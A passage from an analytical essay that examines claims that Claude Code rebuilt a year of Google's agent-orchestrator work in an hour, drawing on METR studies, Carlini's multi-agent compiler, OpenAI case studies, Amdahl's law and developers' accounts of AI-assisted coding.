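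Dogan claimed only that Claude Code had given her "a useful starting point", so the objection has much more force against the headlines than against her claim. A starting point that takes an hour to build could be very useful to a team with several rival designs, because the team could build them all and switch off machines to see which designs lose work. It would be less help in deciding which design copes best with 5,000 agents or will be easiest to upgrade in two years. The team might even choose the wrong design because it looked best in a small test.

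### Whether maintainers would accept agents' code

METR has studied one part of the gap, the difference between code that passes its tests and code that a project would accept. In open-source software, a programmer proposes a change as a "pull request", and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the main code. Automated tests can show that a change does what it should, but maintainers also care whether other people will be able to understand and repair it.

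In METR's *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own programmers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed all the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff examined 15 of the pull requests by hand, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge. All four of the passing ones lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a pull request that had passed, about a third of the time the whole task had taken. This estimate is rough and based on only four cases, but it suggests the agent had done a useful share of the work.

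The follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), was larger and used real maintainers. It drew on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of 500 problems from open-source projects, with solutions scored by automated tests. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 pull requests by AI models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR adjusted the models' results to account for the reviewers' strictness or inconsistency.

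After the adjustment, the models' acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points lower than their score on the automated tests. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke code elsewhere in the program or didn't properly fix the problem. Newer models did better, and METR found that the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality.

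Dogan used a newer model than any in METR's study, and she could ask it for corrections. METR gave each model only one attempt and said it was not concluding that the models were incapable of mergeable work. On the other hand, the original human fixes in the study changed only about 17 lines on average, and the models could follow the existing structure of each project. An orchestrator has far more code where a mistake could go unnoticed.

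A rejection doesn't always mean that the code is bad, as the 68% figure shows. A Hacker News commenter said a senior colleague refused to approve some working scripts because AI had written them and he would have written them differently. The colleague set out to write a better version over a weekend but still hadn't finished a month later, and the commenter was still using the AI's scripts. We only have the commenter's side of this story, but it shows how reviewers can slow production without improving it.

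A more recent benchmark, FrontierCode, applies the maintainers' standard directly. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an agent's change must pass hidden tests and meet criteria written by maintainers, such as following good style and not damaging existing features. A change scores zero if it fails any criterion that a maintainer would consider grounds for blocking it. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on the 50 hardest tasks, with 13.4%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 6.3%, according to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, picked these tasks for their difficulty, so the scores are a poor guide to performance on ordinary work. Newer models have since appeared, and Cognition has moved on to a second version of the benchmark. Still, the scores show that half a year after Dogan's post, the best models usually failed to produce acceptable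 code for hard problems in one attempt.

Orlanski ran a test closer to upgrades, in which agents extended their own code through a series of checkpoints. Opus 4.5's accumulated code passed the core tests at 44.6% of checkpoints, but passed every test for the checkpoint at only 17.4%. For Opus 4.6, the figures were 53.8% and 21.5%. These results are a bigger problem for Dogan's "starting point" than any single rejected change, because a team would have to keep building on that code for months.

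Luu argues that human review is the wrong standard for production code. Centaur, a chip company where Luu used to work, did not review code by default. It had about 20 designers and 20 test engineers, with roughly 1,000 machines constantly generating and running random tests. By Luu's account, it shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. Luu thinks software teams could use similar testing to ship agents' code without reading it.

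For an orchestrator, this would mean cutting off random machines at random moments, thousands of times, and checking that no order goes through twice. A coding agent could write such a test and run it overnight, which would make failure recovery much easier to check than before. But someone has to think to check for duplicate orders. Luu found that, as of June 2026, models were bad at deciding what to vary in these tests and missed basic cases unless a person directed them.

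### Carlini's C compiler

The most informative public attempt to push agents beyond a prototype came a month after Dogan's posts. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes assigning 16 agents to write a C compiler from scratch. A compiler translates code into instructions for a processor. This one was meant to be good enough to build Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Carlini works at Anthropic, so he had an interest in a good result, but he published the code for anyone to test.

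The agents, using Claude Opus 4.6, wrote a 100,000-line compiler in two weeks. The work took nearly 2,000 Claude Code sessions and cost just under $20,000. The compiler can build a working version of Linux for three processor families, as well as several well-known databases and the game Doom. It passes 99% of the tests in most standard compiler test suites.

Carlini coordinated the agents with a very simple system of the kind Dogan had asked for. An agent claimed a task by writing a small text file, and if two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software forced the second to pick another. When an agent finished, a script started a fresh session. Carlini calls this a very early research prototype. It had no central controller, and agents could not send each other messages. It still kept 16 agents busy for two weeks, so a simple orchestrator can be quite useful to someone who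 understands its limits.

The compiler is impressive, but Carlini writes that it is not a drop-in replacement for a real one, since it fails on some projects. The programs it produces run less efficiently than those from GCC, the standard free compiler, even with GCC's optimizations switched off. The agents' assembler and linker, two supporting tools, were still buggy. One early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors needs code that fits into 32 kilobytes, and the agents' version came to more than 60, so the compiler uses GCC for that stage.

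Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but did not fully succeed, because new features and fixes kept breaking things that had worked. Brooks's factors measure the distance to a product in added effort, but in Carlini's case, more hours from the same model would probably not have been enough.

A better model helped a lot, however. Carlini had given the same project to each earlier model in the Claude 4 series. Opus 4.5, which Dogan probably used, was the first to produce a compiler that could pass large test suites, but that compiler could not compile any real large project. Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released only about a month after Dogan's weekend, closed much of this gap between prototype and production.

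The agents also had a lot of help from Carlini, who says most of his effort went into the tests and the environment around the model. When the agents first tried to compile Linux, they all hit the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's work. Carlini then had GCC compile most of the files, chosen at random, and the new compiler only the rest. If Linux broke, a fault lay in the new compiler's share, and the agents could narrow it down by handing more of those files back to GCC. This let each agent work on a different bug.

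A C compiler can be checked against a published standard, large collections of tests and GCC, an existing compiler that reliably gives correct results. A new orchestrator has no equivalent of GCC, and Google's engineers had several designs and had not agreed on which was right. Carlini's result therefore shows what agents can do when their work is easy to check. The orchestrator would have been harder to check, even though a compiler is probably harder to program.

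Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code later in February and was generally impressed, according to Willison (2026) in *The Claude C Compiler*. Lattner concluded that AI is automating implementation, which makes design and the long-term care of software more important.

### Products that agents built at OpenAI

The best evidence against the objection comes from software already in production. In November 2026, Brian Yang of OpenAI spoke at QCon San Francisco, a conference for senior software engineers, about building the system that puts advertisements into ChatGPT. Yang had used Codex from the first day, and according to InfoQ's *Lessons from Building a $100M Product in Six Weeks at OpenAI* (2026), humans wrote none of the code.

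The six weeks in the talk's title are the time the product took to reach $100 million in annualized revenue, not the time it took to build. Reuters' *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue* (2026) confirms that the count began at launch. Annualized revenue is the current rate of sales projected over a year, so OpenAI had collected much less than $100 million by then. The figure is also a poor measure of the software, because advertisers were paying to reach ChatGPT's enormous audience. Yang's summary of the talk doesn't give the building time, which would be the number to compare with Dogan's hour.

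Even so, this was a production system, with real users and paying customers. It was running by March 2026, so at least its first version came from agents of roughly the same generation as Dogan's. This is evidence that agents of that period could write more than toy programs.

In Yang's account, humans still decided what to build, chose the architecture and approved each release. The team used several layers of testing, ran agents in isolated environments and reviewed their pull requests in batches. The problems Yang named included sloppy code and unsafe actions by agents.

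Yang's main example was reducing the delay on a complex part of a production system. Agents measured the delay, looked for its causes, tried improvements and ran tests to check that nothing else had broken, then repeated this until the improvement held. This is part of the eight-ninths that worried Brooks, and agents could do it because they could measure the result of every attempt. Agents could improve an orchestrator's behavior under heavy load in the same way. Security suits this approach less well, because no measurement covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

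Every's *OpenAI Gave Us a Glimpse Into Their AI Coding Playbook* (2025) reports that four engineers used Codex to build the Android version of OpenAI's Sora app in 28 days. ZenML's *Building and Scaling Codex* adds that a version for OpenAI's own staff was ready after 18 days, so getting from internal use to public release took only ten more. The engineers had a big advantage because an iPhone version already existed and Codex could consult its code. Like GCC in Carlini's project, the iPhone app showed what the right result was in most cases.

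OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a bigger project that took longer. The team worked on its software almost entirely through prompts. When an agent failed, the engineers asked what it was missing and supplied that, instead of telling it to try harder. In a passage that a commenter copied to Hacker News, the team reports that after five months it had about a million lines of code and roughly 1,500 merged pull requests. The team had grown from three engineers to seven, and hundreds of people inside OpenAI had used the product.

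These cases come from a company that sells Codex and had an incentive to publicize its successes, so typical projects probably go less well. They are still a more useful guide than Brooks's factors. With agents writing nearly all the code, small teams of strong engineers needed between one and five months to make something that other people could use. A Google team that had picked one of its designs in early January might have expected to take about as long. The AX preview came out four and a half months after Dogan's weekend.

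## How much of the year went on coding

By Dogan's account, Google had not chosen a design, which a team must do before it can build a product. In a reply quoted by PPC Land, Paul Graham, a co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote that the episode showed an aspect of AI he hadn't thought about before, that "it cuts through bureaucracy". He reasoned that indecision can paralyze a big organization, but AI will produce a first version anyway.

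Many programmers on Hacker News agreed that most of the year had not gone on coding, but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. In frontpage's copy of the thread, the user OJFord argued that the team had spent the year disagreeing about the approach, getting people to commit and getting support from other teams, and that Claude Code had only done the coding, which was never the problem. Another user, le-mark, found the result uninteresting for the same reason, recalling simple projects that dragged on for months while the requirements changed and the people in charge hesitated, often until the projects were cancelled.

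A third commenter, martythemaniak, estimated that Claude Code might write one to three thousand lines of good code in an hour. If Google's team had produced only that much in a year, its engineers would have written about ten lines a day between them, which is implausible. The commenter concluded that they must have spent the time learning, discarding versions and waiting for other teams. This is a good argument against the idea that the team spent the whole year writing code and Claude Code just wrote it faster. But it doesn't show how the team divided its time, and a team that built several versions surely wrote far more code than Claude Code did.

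Graham and his critics disagree about whether the rest of the year was necessary. If it was mostly indecision, a tool that avoids that delay could save Google most of a year. If the team needed the time to work out what to build and win support for it, Claude Code skipped that work and someone still has to do it.

A commenter called magicalhippo described a case in which most of the time really was wasted. The commenter's company has about ten developers and sells software to large firms. A minor change for one of these customers takes many meetings with a dozen people, and the developers have to repeat everything at least three times because the people keep changing. Once the right people meet, the change takes a brief discussion and about an hour of coding and testing. This is bureaucracy in Graham's sense, but a coding agent would hardly help, because it could save at most about an hour.

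### Exploration, agreement and delay

The time engineers spend not coding can produce knowledge, an agreement or nothing. Suppose two engineers working on the retailer's orchestrator spend a week measuring how much it slows down when it logs every website. They learn something that improves the next version. Then they wait a week for a manager to come back from holiday and approve the next test, and learn nothing. They spend another week persuading the company's database team to store the log. This teaches them little about orchestrators, but the system can't run without that team's help. A coding agent can skip all three weeks, but someone will still have to do the measuring and persuading later.

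The critics sometimes wrote as if the team could not have wasted any of the year. One commenter parodied them by posing as a sceptic who counts meetings, ticket-sorting and the "moral struggle" over how to write variable names as the real work. The parody is fair, because some of what organizations do between versions of a program has no value to anyone.

Approvals are harder to classify because they can obstruct a team and still be valuable. *decisions not dates*, an essay on managing engineers, describes a team that can't launch anything without a user research study and consent from the architecture team, the security team and whoever owns the customer accounts. The essay still describes human review as extremely valuable for "load-bearing" decisions, those that shape many later ones, even when AI does much of the work. One such decision is whether an orchestrator should have a single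 controller, since almost everything else in the system depends on it.

A Hacker News user called aspenmartin wrote that building anything at a very large company means finding out which table holds the data, working out whom to ask and then chasing people who don't answer. The commenter didn't blame these delays on indecision or bad managers. Dogan's prototype avoided them because it used nothing proprietary, so she had no internal data to find and no colleagues to chase. A version for use inside Google would face all of these delays.

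Dogan's own explanation was that it is hard to build infrastructure that works for many uses at a large company. Sean Goedecke, who writes about engineering at such companies, makes a similar argument about their code. He thinks the code is awkward because balancing features against each other is difficult, though outsiders assume that better organization would fix it. In his view, the value comes from the millions of small decisions about how to balance those features. The number of possible conflicts also grows faster than the number of features. Ten features form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190. An orchestrator for one weekend test has to satisfy one person, so it avoids most of these conflicts.

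Dogan's posts give some support to both Graham and his critics. Her remark that "not everyone is aligned" fits Graham's picture of an organization that can't decide. Her later reply that the team had spent 12 months validating options fits the critics better, because validating options is exploration. Her strongest complaints about red tape, including one that most developers have long been unable to "just make things happen", were about the whole industry and didn't mention the orchestrator. When she discussed the orchestrator, she acknowledged that inertia can be real, then turned to the problem's difficulty. PPC Land reports as fact that organizational complexity lengthened the project, which is plausible, but it cites no evidence beyond these posts.

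On balance the posts suggest that exploration was the larger part, though disagreement could have added delay. Dogan wrote that by the end of the year she knew the ideal architectural pattern, while Google still had no clear winner. If both statements are true, she had finished exploring before Google reached agreement. To her, any further debate would have looked like bureaucracy. Colleagues who preferred another design may have thought they were still preventing a mistake, but Dogan didn't describe their objections.

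### Amdahl's law on a 2,000-hour year

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as that part's share of the job allows. He was thinking of computers with many processors, but the rule applies equally well to a software project:

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Here *p* is the share of the time that the part originally takes, *s* is how many times faster that part becomes, and *S* is how many times faster the whole job becomes.

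A person who works 40 hours a week for 50 weeks works 2,000 hours. If coding is 20% of that, it takes 400 hours. An agent that does it in one hour speeds up coding by a factor of 400 (*s* = 400), but the project still takes 1,601 hours, so it is about 1.25 times as fast. If coding is 80% of the year, the agent replaces 1,600 hours with one and the project takes 401 hours, which is about 5 times as fast. Coding would have to take up 98% of the year for the agent to shrink the project to one 40-hour week.

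The speedup depends mainly on the share of the year that went on coding, and Google has published no breakdown. Claude Code's exact time makes little difference. If coding was 20% of the year and Claude Code had needed ten hours instead of one, the project would still have been 1.24 times faster. Team size doesn't affect the result, because a team of ten with the same division of work would get the same speedup.

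In one project that Willison (2026) links to, a team at a company called Reco used AI to rewrite JSONata, a small language for querying data. The team had a first working version after 7 hours, then ran the old and new versions side by side for a week to confirm that they gave the same results. Even if the AI had written the code instantly, the team would have saved only 7 hours out of about 175, or 4%. This was also an unusually easy case, since the design was settled and JSONata came with tests.

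Amdahl's law assumes that speeding up one part of a project leaves the others unchanged, which may not hold for Google's. Its engineers wrote several versions partly to learn from them, and nobody could compare the designs until those versions existed. If coding took 20% of the year and faster coding also halved the other 1,600 hours, the project would take 801 hours and be 2.5 times faster. If engineers instead had to spend an extra 200 hours understanding code they hadn't written, it would take 1,801 hours and be only 1.11 times faster.

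### How developers spend their weeks

Developers seem to spend much less time coding than most people imagine. For *Time Warp* (2025), Microsoft developers estimated how they divided their hours in a typical week. Coding took about 11%, communication and meetings 12%, debugging 9%, designing new systems 6% and reviewing other people's code 5%. Many smaller activities took up the rest. Coding and debugging together took 20%, the same as the lower share in the calculation above.

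Other studies give higher numbers, mostly because they divide the week differently. The 21 developers in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) estimated that they spent 29% of their time writing code, 14% debugging, 10% running tests and 17% in meetings. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites a study that put coding above 60%, including related activities such as debugging and restructuring old code.

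The table applies these shares to a 2,000-hour year in which an agent reduces all the coding to one hour.

| Coding share | Basis | Hours left | Times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | *Time Warp*, writing code only | 1,781 | 1.12 |
| 20% | *Time Warp*, writing and debugging | 1,601 | 1.25 |
| 43% | 21 developers' estimates, writing and debugging | 1,141 | 1.75 |
| 60% | Broad definition cited in *Knowledge Activation* | 801 | 2.50 |
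| 80% | Hypothetical | 401 | 4.99 |

None of these studies is about Google's team, which probably spent more time coding than average because it was building a new system several times over. The studies cover whole working weeks, including mentoring, training and maintaining old software. It seems plausible that coding took between a fifth and a half of the team's time on the orchestrator. If so, an agent that took over the coding would have made the year's work at most 1.25 to 2 times faster.

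*Knowledge Activation* also reports that coding would fill 20% of the ideal week for the 484 Microsoft developers who took part, against 11% of their actual week. Even in that ideal week, they would spend four-fifths of their time on other work, so programmers apparently don't regard all non-coding work as bureaucracy.

### METR's productivity trials

The calculations so far also assume that coding with an agent takes almost no time. In the best-known controlled trial, AI tools made programmers slower. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on METR's experiment with 16 developers and 246 tasks from mature projects, on which the developers had worked for five years on average. METR randomly decided whether a developer could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: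 2% to 39%).

Screen recordings help explain this result. Becker and colleagues labelled what the developers were doing, moment by moment, on 74 of the tasks. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time coding and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output. They were also idle slightly more often.

The first trial used tools from early 2025. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who returned from the first trial, AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18%, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include the possibility that AI had no effect.

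METR considers these estimates very weak evidence and thinks the true speedup was probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even on half of their tasks and for $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks for this reason. One didn't submit tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand, because METR might have forbidden AI for them. The trial was therefore missing the tasks on which AI helped most, and building a new orchestrator from a short description might well have been such a task. Some participants also worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to say how long a task had taken.

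Neither trial contradicts Dogan, because she was starting from nothing, which she said frees the result from old baggage, while METR's developers had to fit their changes into large existing programs. The trials are a better guide to what would happen after the first hour, once her prototype had become an existing program. If agents cut coding time by only 18%, a team that spends 400 hours a year on coding would save 72 of them.

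The trials can't tell us anything about Graham's bureaucracy, because each developer chose a task and did it without needing a committee to agree.

### How Anthropic's team builds Claude Code

The Claude Code team at Anthropic works roughly as Graham would recommend. The team calculates that Claude writes or helps write 90% of its code. Adam Wolff, an engineer on the team, explains in his talk *Engineering at AI Speed* that teams used to spend a long time on requirements and design documents because building the wrong thing wasted so much work. He can now prototype almost any change he thinks of by the end of the day, so he prefers to test an architecture by releasing it, first to colleagues and then to customers.

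Wolff's most striking example is a failed attempt to change how Claude Code stored users' conversations. It kept them in plain text files, which worked, but he replaced the files with SQLite, a small, widely used database, because he expected it to keep the data safe when somebody had several copies of Claude Code open. In less than a week, users were complaining that the program wouldn't start, because a component that SQLite needed didn't work on their computers. Then a colleague showed him that SQLite handled several copies badly, for instance by locking the entire database whenever one copy wrote to it. Wolff removed SQLite after about two weeks. He was glad to have tried it, because conventional wisdom favored the database and turned out to be wrong for this product.

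That is much quicker than a year of debate, but reading SQLite's documentation might have been quicker still. The limitations that settled the matter were described there, and Wolff admits he hadn't looked into it very far. A sceptical colleague at a design meeting could have raised the problem before any customer's program failed to start.

Another of his examples shows that exploration can take months even when code is quick to write. Claude Code runs commands on the user's computer, and Wolff's first version could run only one at a time. This made the agent slow, so he deleted the code along with its many tests. The replacement could run commands in parallel but lost each user's personal settings, and his colleagues made him withdraw it after about a day. He needed three weeks to work out how to copy the settings, then seven months to deal with users' strange configurations. Claude could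 write the code for each case quickly, but the team didn't know the cases existed until users ran into them.

Claude Code is also unusually well suited to this approach. It runs on one person's machine, the team's colleagues use it all day and complain right away, and the team can quickly return to an earlier version. An orchestrator that other teams depend on is harder to withdraw, because their unfinished jobs may exist only in its log. An audience member asked how the method would work in finance, with its compliance rules and red tape. Wolff had a commercial reason to claim that Claude Code cuts through red tape, since Anthropic sells it, but he said he hadn't thought about the question in depth and suggested starting with internal tools.

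### Maganti's syntaqlite

Graham's theory is easier to test on a project without bureaucracy. Lalit Maganti had wanted better tools for checking and formatting SQLite queries for eight years. He kept putting the project off because it looked hard and tedious, with more than 400 grammar rules to work through and no formal specification. In *Eight years of wanting, three months of building with AI*, Maganti (2026) describes building the tools, which he called syntaqlite, with coding agents in about 250 hours of evenings, weekends and holidays.

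For most of January he let Claude Code write the code and make almost all the design decisions. By the end of the month he had working tools and more than 500 tests. Then he reviewed the code in detail and found he didn't understand large parts of it. Functions were scattered across files for no clear reason, and the code was too fragile to extend. He threw it away and started again, this time making every decision himself and checking every change. He released syntaqlite in mid-March.

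Graham is right on one point. Maganti says AI got him past his doubts by giving him something concrete to criticize, which he found much easier than thinking about designs in his head. He discarded the first version, but it ended eight years of hesitation and showed that the approach could work.

The design work went badly, however. Where Maganti didn't yet know what he wanted, he found AI "somewhere between unhelpful and harmful". He spent weeks following it through designs that seemed productive but then failed, and he wonders whether he would have worked out the architecture faster alone. He also kept postponing hard decisions because the agent could always restructure the code later, and meanwhile the muddled code made it harder for him to think. Graham expects that being able to produce code easily will overcome indecision, but it also caused some of Maganti's.

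Maganti had nobody to persuade and no approvals to wait for, so bureaucracy can't explain the weeks he lost on architecture. Google's engineers would presumably have faced similar work even without any committees. Dogan had a better experience with Claude Code's design choices, but she judged them after a year of comparisons, while Maganti was still finding out what he needed.

A company can also save time by cutting the work that produces knowledge. *A quote from voxium* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a complaint from an anonymous engineer half a month into a new job at a big company. According to the engineer, Claude Code produced the specifications, code, tests and tickets, and nobody read any of it. Managers kept repeating that pushing code was not the bottleneck and asking why everyone was so slow. This is one newcomer's angry post and may be exaggerated, but managers who think everything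 except coding is delay could easily create such a workplace.

### Whether a first version can shorten the argument

Graham's remark also suggests that a quick first version might shorten the debate, because a team could run its rival designs instead of arguing about them. In the comment about missing data and unanswered messages, aspenmartin likewise hoped that AI systems could build trial versions in days and test them on real data, so that companies could choose between options they had never been able to afford.

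How much time prototypes save depends on what people disagree about. Suppose one team uses the orchestrator to place orders and wants it to log every step, so that no order goes through twice. Another team only reads web pages, doesn't mind rereading a few, and wants speed. They argue for a month about whether full logging is too slow, and then an agent builds both versions so they can test them. If full logging adds 2% to the running time, the second team stops objecting, and the prototypes have saved months. If it doubles the running time, both teams were right about their own needs, and they still have to decide whose needs matter more or whether to maintain two systems.

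Google's experience is evidence against the more ambitious idea, because its engineers already had several working versions to compare and still hadn't chosen one. When a Hacker News user suggested that Claude Code had found by itself the solution the team had argued about for months, another user, OJFord, replied that the team had needed that time to agree that it was the solution. Having Claude produce it therefore wouldn't help, OJFord argued, unless everyone had agreed to accept whatever Claude said.

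Google's versions probably took a lot of work, and people are reluctant to give up something they spent months on. Wolff abandoned his database after two weeks and Maganti threw away a month of work, but both might have defended their code harder if it had taken a year. People may therefore be more willing to concede an argument when versions are quick to build, even if building them doesn't show who is right.

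They also give people more to argue about. Wolff advises releasing everything and editing later. He says this takes a lot of suppression of ego, because two friends may build very similar features and then have to choose between them. Claude Code still has several overlapping features, and the team hasn't worked out how they fit together. On Hacker News, the user esafak hoped that developers could deliver software before anyone had time to dither, and asked what people could complain about once it was done. Another user, shakehar, replied that the faster developers iterate, the more people will change their minds.

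One company's experience supports esafak. IT Revolution, which runs conferences for technology managers, presents a talk by an engineering leader named Warner, whose company depended on an 18-year-old survey platform for 30% to 40% of its revenue. Instead of spending months on planning and staffing, two engineers built a replacement with AI in 90 days and posted video demonstrations every day. The main bottleneck shifted from engineering to feedback from the rest of the company. The daily videos probably prevented some long arguments, because people could object to something they had seen the day before. But the engineers were replacing a system whose purpose everyone knew, and the company's executives protected them directly. Executives can reduce bureaucracy without AI, so it is hard to say how much of the time saved was due to AI.

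## Whether three paragraphs already held the team's knowledge

If Google's engineers spent much of 2025 working out what to build, Dogan's prompt may have included what they learned. In frontpage's copy of the Hacker News thread, a user, yodon, asked whether she could have written the same description a year earlier. Yodon said that plenty of orchestrators already existed but rarely did exactly what anyone wanted, so the hard part was usually defining the problem.

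If Dogan could have written the description in January 2025, the year of exploration added little to the prototype, and the team had mostly lacked a good enough model. If she couldn't have, Claude Code's one-hour prototype relied on what the team learned that year, and a team with a new problem should expect to do its own exploring before it gets a similar result.

Gene Sobolev, who replied to Dogan's posts, had an experience that favors the view that the year was necessary. PPC Land quotes him as saying that he had reproduced a system in a couple of hours after working on it for three years, "but that's only because I worked on it for 3 years". A new idea, he added, had taken him a few months to understand conceptually. (PPC Land prints nearly the same remark again further down and credits it to "one commenter", so a quick reader might count two witnesses.)

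Sobolev's explanation is plausible, but he didn't test it. Nobody without his three years of experience tried to rebuild the system, so he couldn't know how much worse they would have done. He may also have been able to consult the old code, which would have helped a newcomer too.

### Dogan's descriptions of her prompt

Dogan's remarks about the prompt seem to conflict. She wrote that coding agents do well "when prompted with the best ideas that survived" the year, but also that Claude Code came up with the ideal pattern "without instructions".

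Readers relied on whichever remark supported their view. *The Influentists* uses the one about surviving ideas to conclude that Dogan had already done the foundational thinking and guided the AI with architectural concepts. The Hacker News user oncallthrow thought she had given Claude Code the problem without the solution.

Both of Dogan's remarks can be true if her ideas described what the system should do and the pattern described how to arrange its parts. Suppose she wrote that a job must survive the loss of any machine and that users must be able to disconnect and return. The team might have learned during the year that these two requirements mattered most. If she left the architecture open and Claude Code chose a single controller with a log, she prompted it with ideas that survived, and it found the pattern without instructions.

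Her remarks may also refer to different moments. She was still improving the program when she first posted, and her later prompts that weekend could have contained more of the team's ideas than the original three paragraphs did. The sentence about surviving ideas could also have been general advice, since its subject is "coding agents" and not her own session. That is less likely, because she went on to mention a toy version and a time of about an hour, both details of her own case.

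If the prompt spelled out the winning architecture, Claude Code didn't find it alone. Only Dogan has reported on the prompt, and she may misjudge it, because experts often don't notice how much of an answer they include in a question.

### Four routes for the design

Knowledge of the right design could have reached the prototype in four ways. The most direct is a prompt that states the solution, such as "use one controller and have it log every event". Claude Code would then only have had to write the code. If Dogan remembered correctly, her phrase "without instructions" means the prompt didn't state the overall pattern, but it could still have included smaller hints.

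A prompt can also frame the problem so precisely that few solutions fit. An engineer at the retailer might write that agents will place orders, and that no order may go through twice, even if a machine crashes just after placing one. The designer would then almost have to give every order a unique number and keep a record somewhere other than the agent's machine, though the prompt mentions neither. An engineer who had never seen a duplicate order might ask only for a system that restarts agents when they crash, which many designs would satisfy, including ones that can place the same order twice.

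When oncallthrow argued that Claude Code had worked from a mere description of the problem, a user called mcphage reasonably asked whether this was the description that "came out of the year of project refinement". Another commenter, imbusy111, doubted that Claude Code could have produced the description. It could certainly have written three paragraphs about orchestrators, but someone would still have had to know whether they specified the right things.

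The design could instead have come from Claude's training data, which includes a huge amount of public code and writing about software. One Hacker News user wondered whether that data included Google's own code from the previous year. Willison, posting as simonw, thought this very unlikely because the software was internal to Google. Public designs are a much more likely source.

Finally, an expert can steer the agent and recognize a good result. Dogan wrote that Claude Code gave her "some good recommendations", which suggests she chose among its proposals at least some of the time. If an agent offers three designs and an expert picks the best, the finished program reflects her judgment even if her prompt didn't.

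The routes have different consequences for a newcomer who hasn't spent a year on the problem. If the design came from Dogan's framing or steering, a newcomer would probably have got a worse prototype. If it came from the training data, the newcomer might have got the same prototype without knowing it was good, and might have thrown it away or trusted a bad one just as readily.

### Clever Hans

A commenter called QuadmasterXLII claimed that language models do vastly better on questions whose writer already knows the answer, and compared the episode to the case of Clever Hans. Hans was a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to solve arithmetic problems by tapping out the answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans usually failed when he couldn't see anyone who knew the answer. People watching him unknowingly grew tense as he tapped and relaxed slightly at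 the right number, which Hans took as a signal to stop.

The comparison fits steering best, because Hans needed a reaction while he was answering. A user who reads a draft plan and types "are you sure we need two controllers?" gives a similar signal, perhaps without meaning to. If Dogan pasted in her three paragraphs and left, Claude Code received no reactions. The prompt's framing could still have led it toward an answer, as a leading question does, but Hans didn't rely on how questions were worded.

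The comparison is limited because Hans couldn't do arithmetic at all and failed once the signals were removed, whereas Claude Code wrote thousands of lines of code that run. Unconscious hints from Dogan could at most explain why it chose one architecture over another. The commenter Kim_Bruning added that Hans's real skill, reading people, deserved more respect than the arithmetic he appeared to do. A one-dollar component can do arithmetic, while companies now spend billions on getting machines to read people. If Claude Code did infer what an experienced engineer wanted from a vague description, that would be useful in itself.

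A test like Pfungst's could help answer yodon's question. An engineer who knows distributed systems but has never built an orchestrator for AI agents would write a three-paragraph prompt, and Dogan would judge the result without knowing who wrote the prompt. Nobody has reported such a test.

### Ten decisions in one sentence

Many people found the shortness of the prompt impressive, but a short prompt can specify a design quite narrowly. Someone could write this to a coding agent:

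> Have one controller write all shared state. Log every step, save regular snapshots and restart lost agents automatically. Isolate each agent, let users reconnect and allow branching from earlier steps. Hand out work from a queue, route all messages through the controller and number every order.

The sentence has 44 words and settles ten yes-or-no decisions. Ten such decisions allow

$$2^{10} = 1{,}024$$

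different designs, and the sentence picks out one of them. A team might need a year to learn which one it wants and a few seconds to read the answer aloud. Three paragraphs have room for several times as many decisions.

In Google's announcement of AX, Dogan and Bao described the system's five main capabilities in about 200 words, which would fit in three paragraphs. Dogan's January prompt may have looked nothing like it, but the announcement shows that an expert can fit the main choices behind an orchestrator into that space.

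So the number of decisions in the prompt matters much more than its length. If it included none of the ten, Claude Code made them all. Dogan's posts support this possibility, since she called the prompt a description of the problem and said it had "no real details".

Suppose that is what happened. A model choosing at random would hit the right design once in 1,024 attempts, but models don't choose at random. If the conventional answer to each decision is right and the model picks it 90% of the time, it gets all ten right in about 35% of attempts. If the prompt had already settled six of the ten, the figure would be 66%. Real decisions also depend on one another, and Dogan may have counted several of the 1,024 designs as good. Her result is therefore quite believable even if the prompt revealed none of the answers, provided the best design was fairly conventional.

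That condition matters because a model that always proposed the conventional design would seem to show good judgment whenever the convention was right. It would fail in cases like Wolff's, where the widely recommended database turned out to be wrong for Claude Code. Google's engineers might have spent a year confirming that the obvious design was best, in which case they would have known something that Claude Code had only assumed, even though both produced the same design. Even oncallthrow conceded that Claude Code might have reached the correct solution by coincidence.

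In the same thread, Willison wrote that coding agents don't need to have seen a system before, and that he could get a great implementation of one of his own unreleased projects by describing it in a couple of detailed paragraphs. This is evidence that a model can do more than copy a public program. But Willison had designed those projects himself, and his paragraphs were detailed by his own account, so he was in much the same position as Sobolev.

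### Orchestrators that were already public

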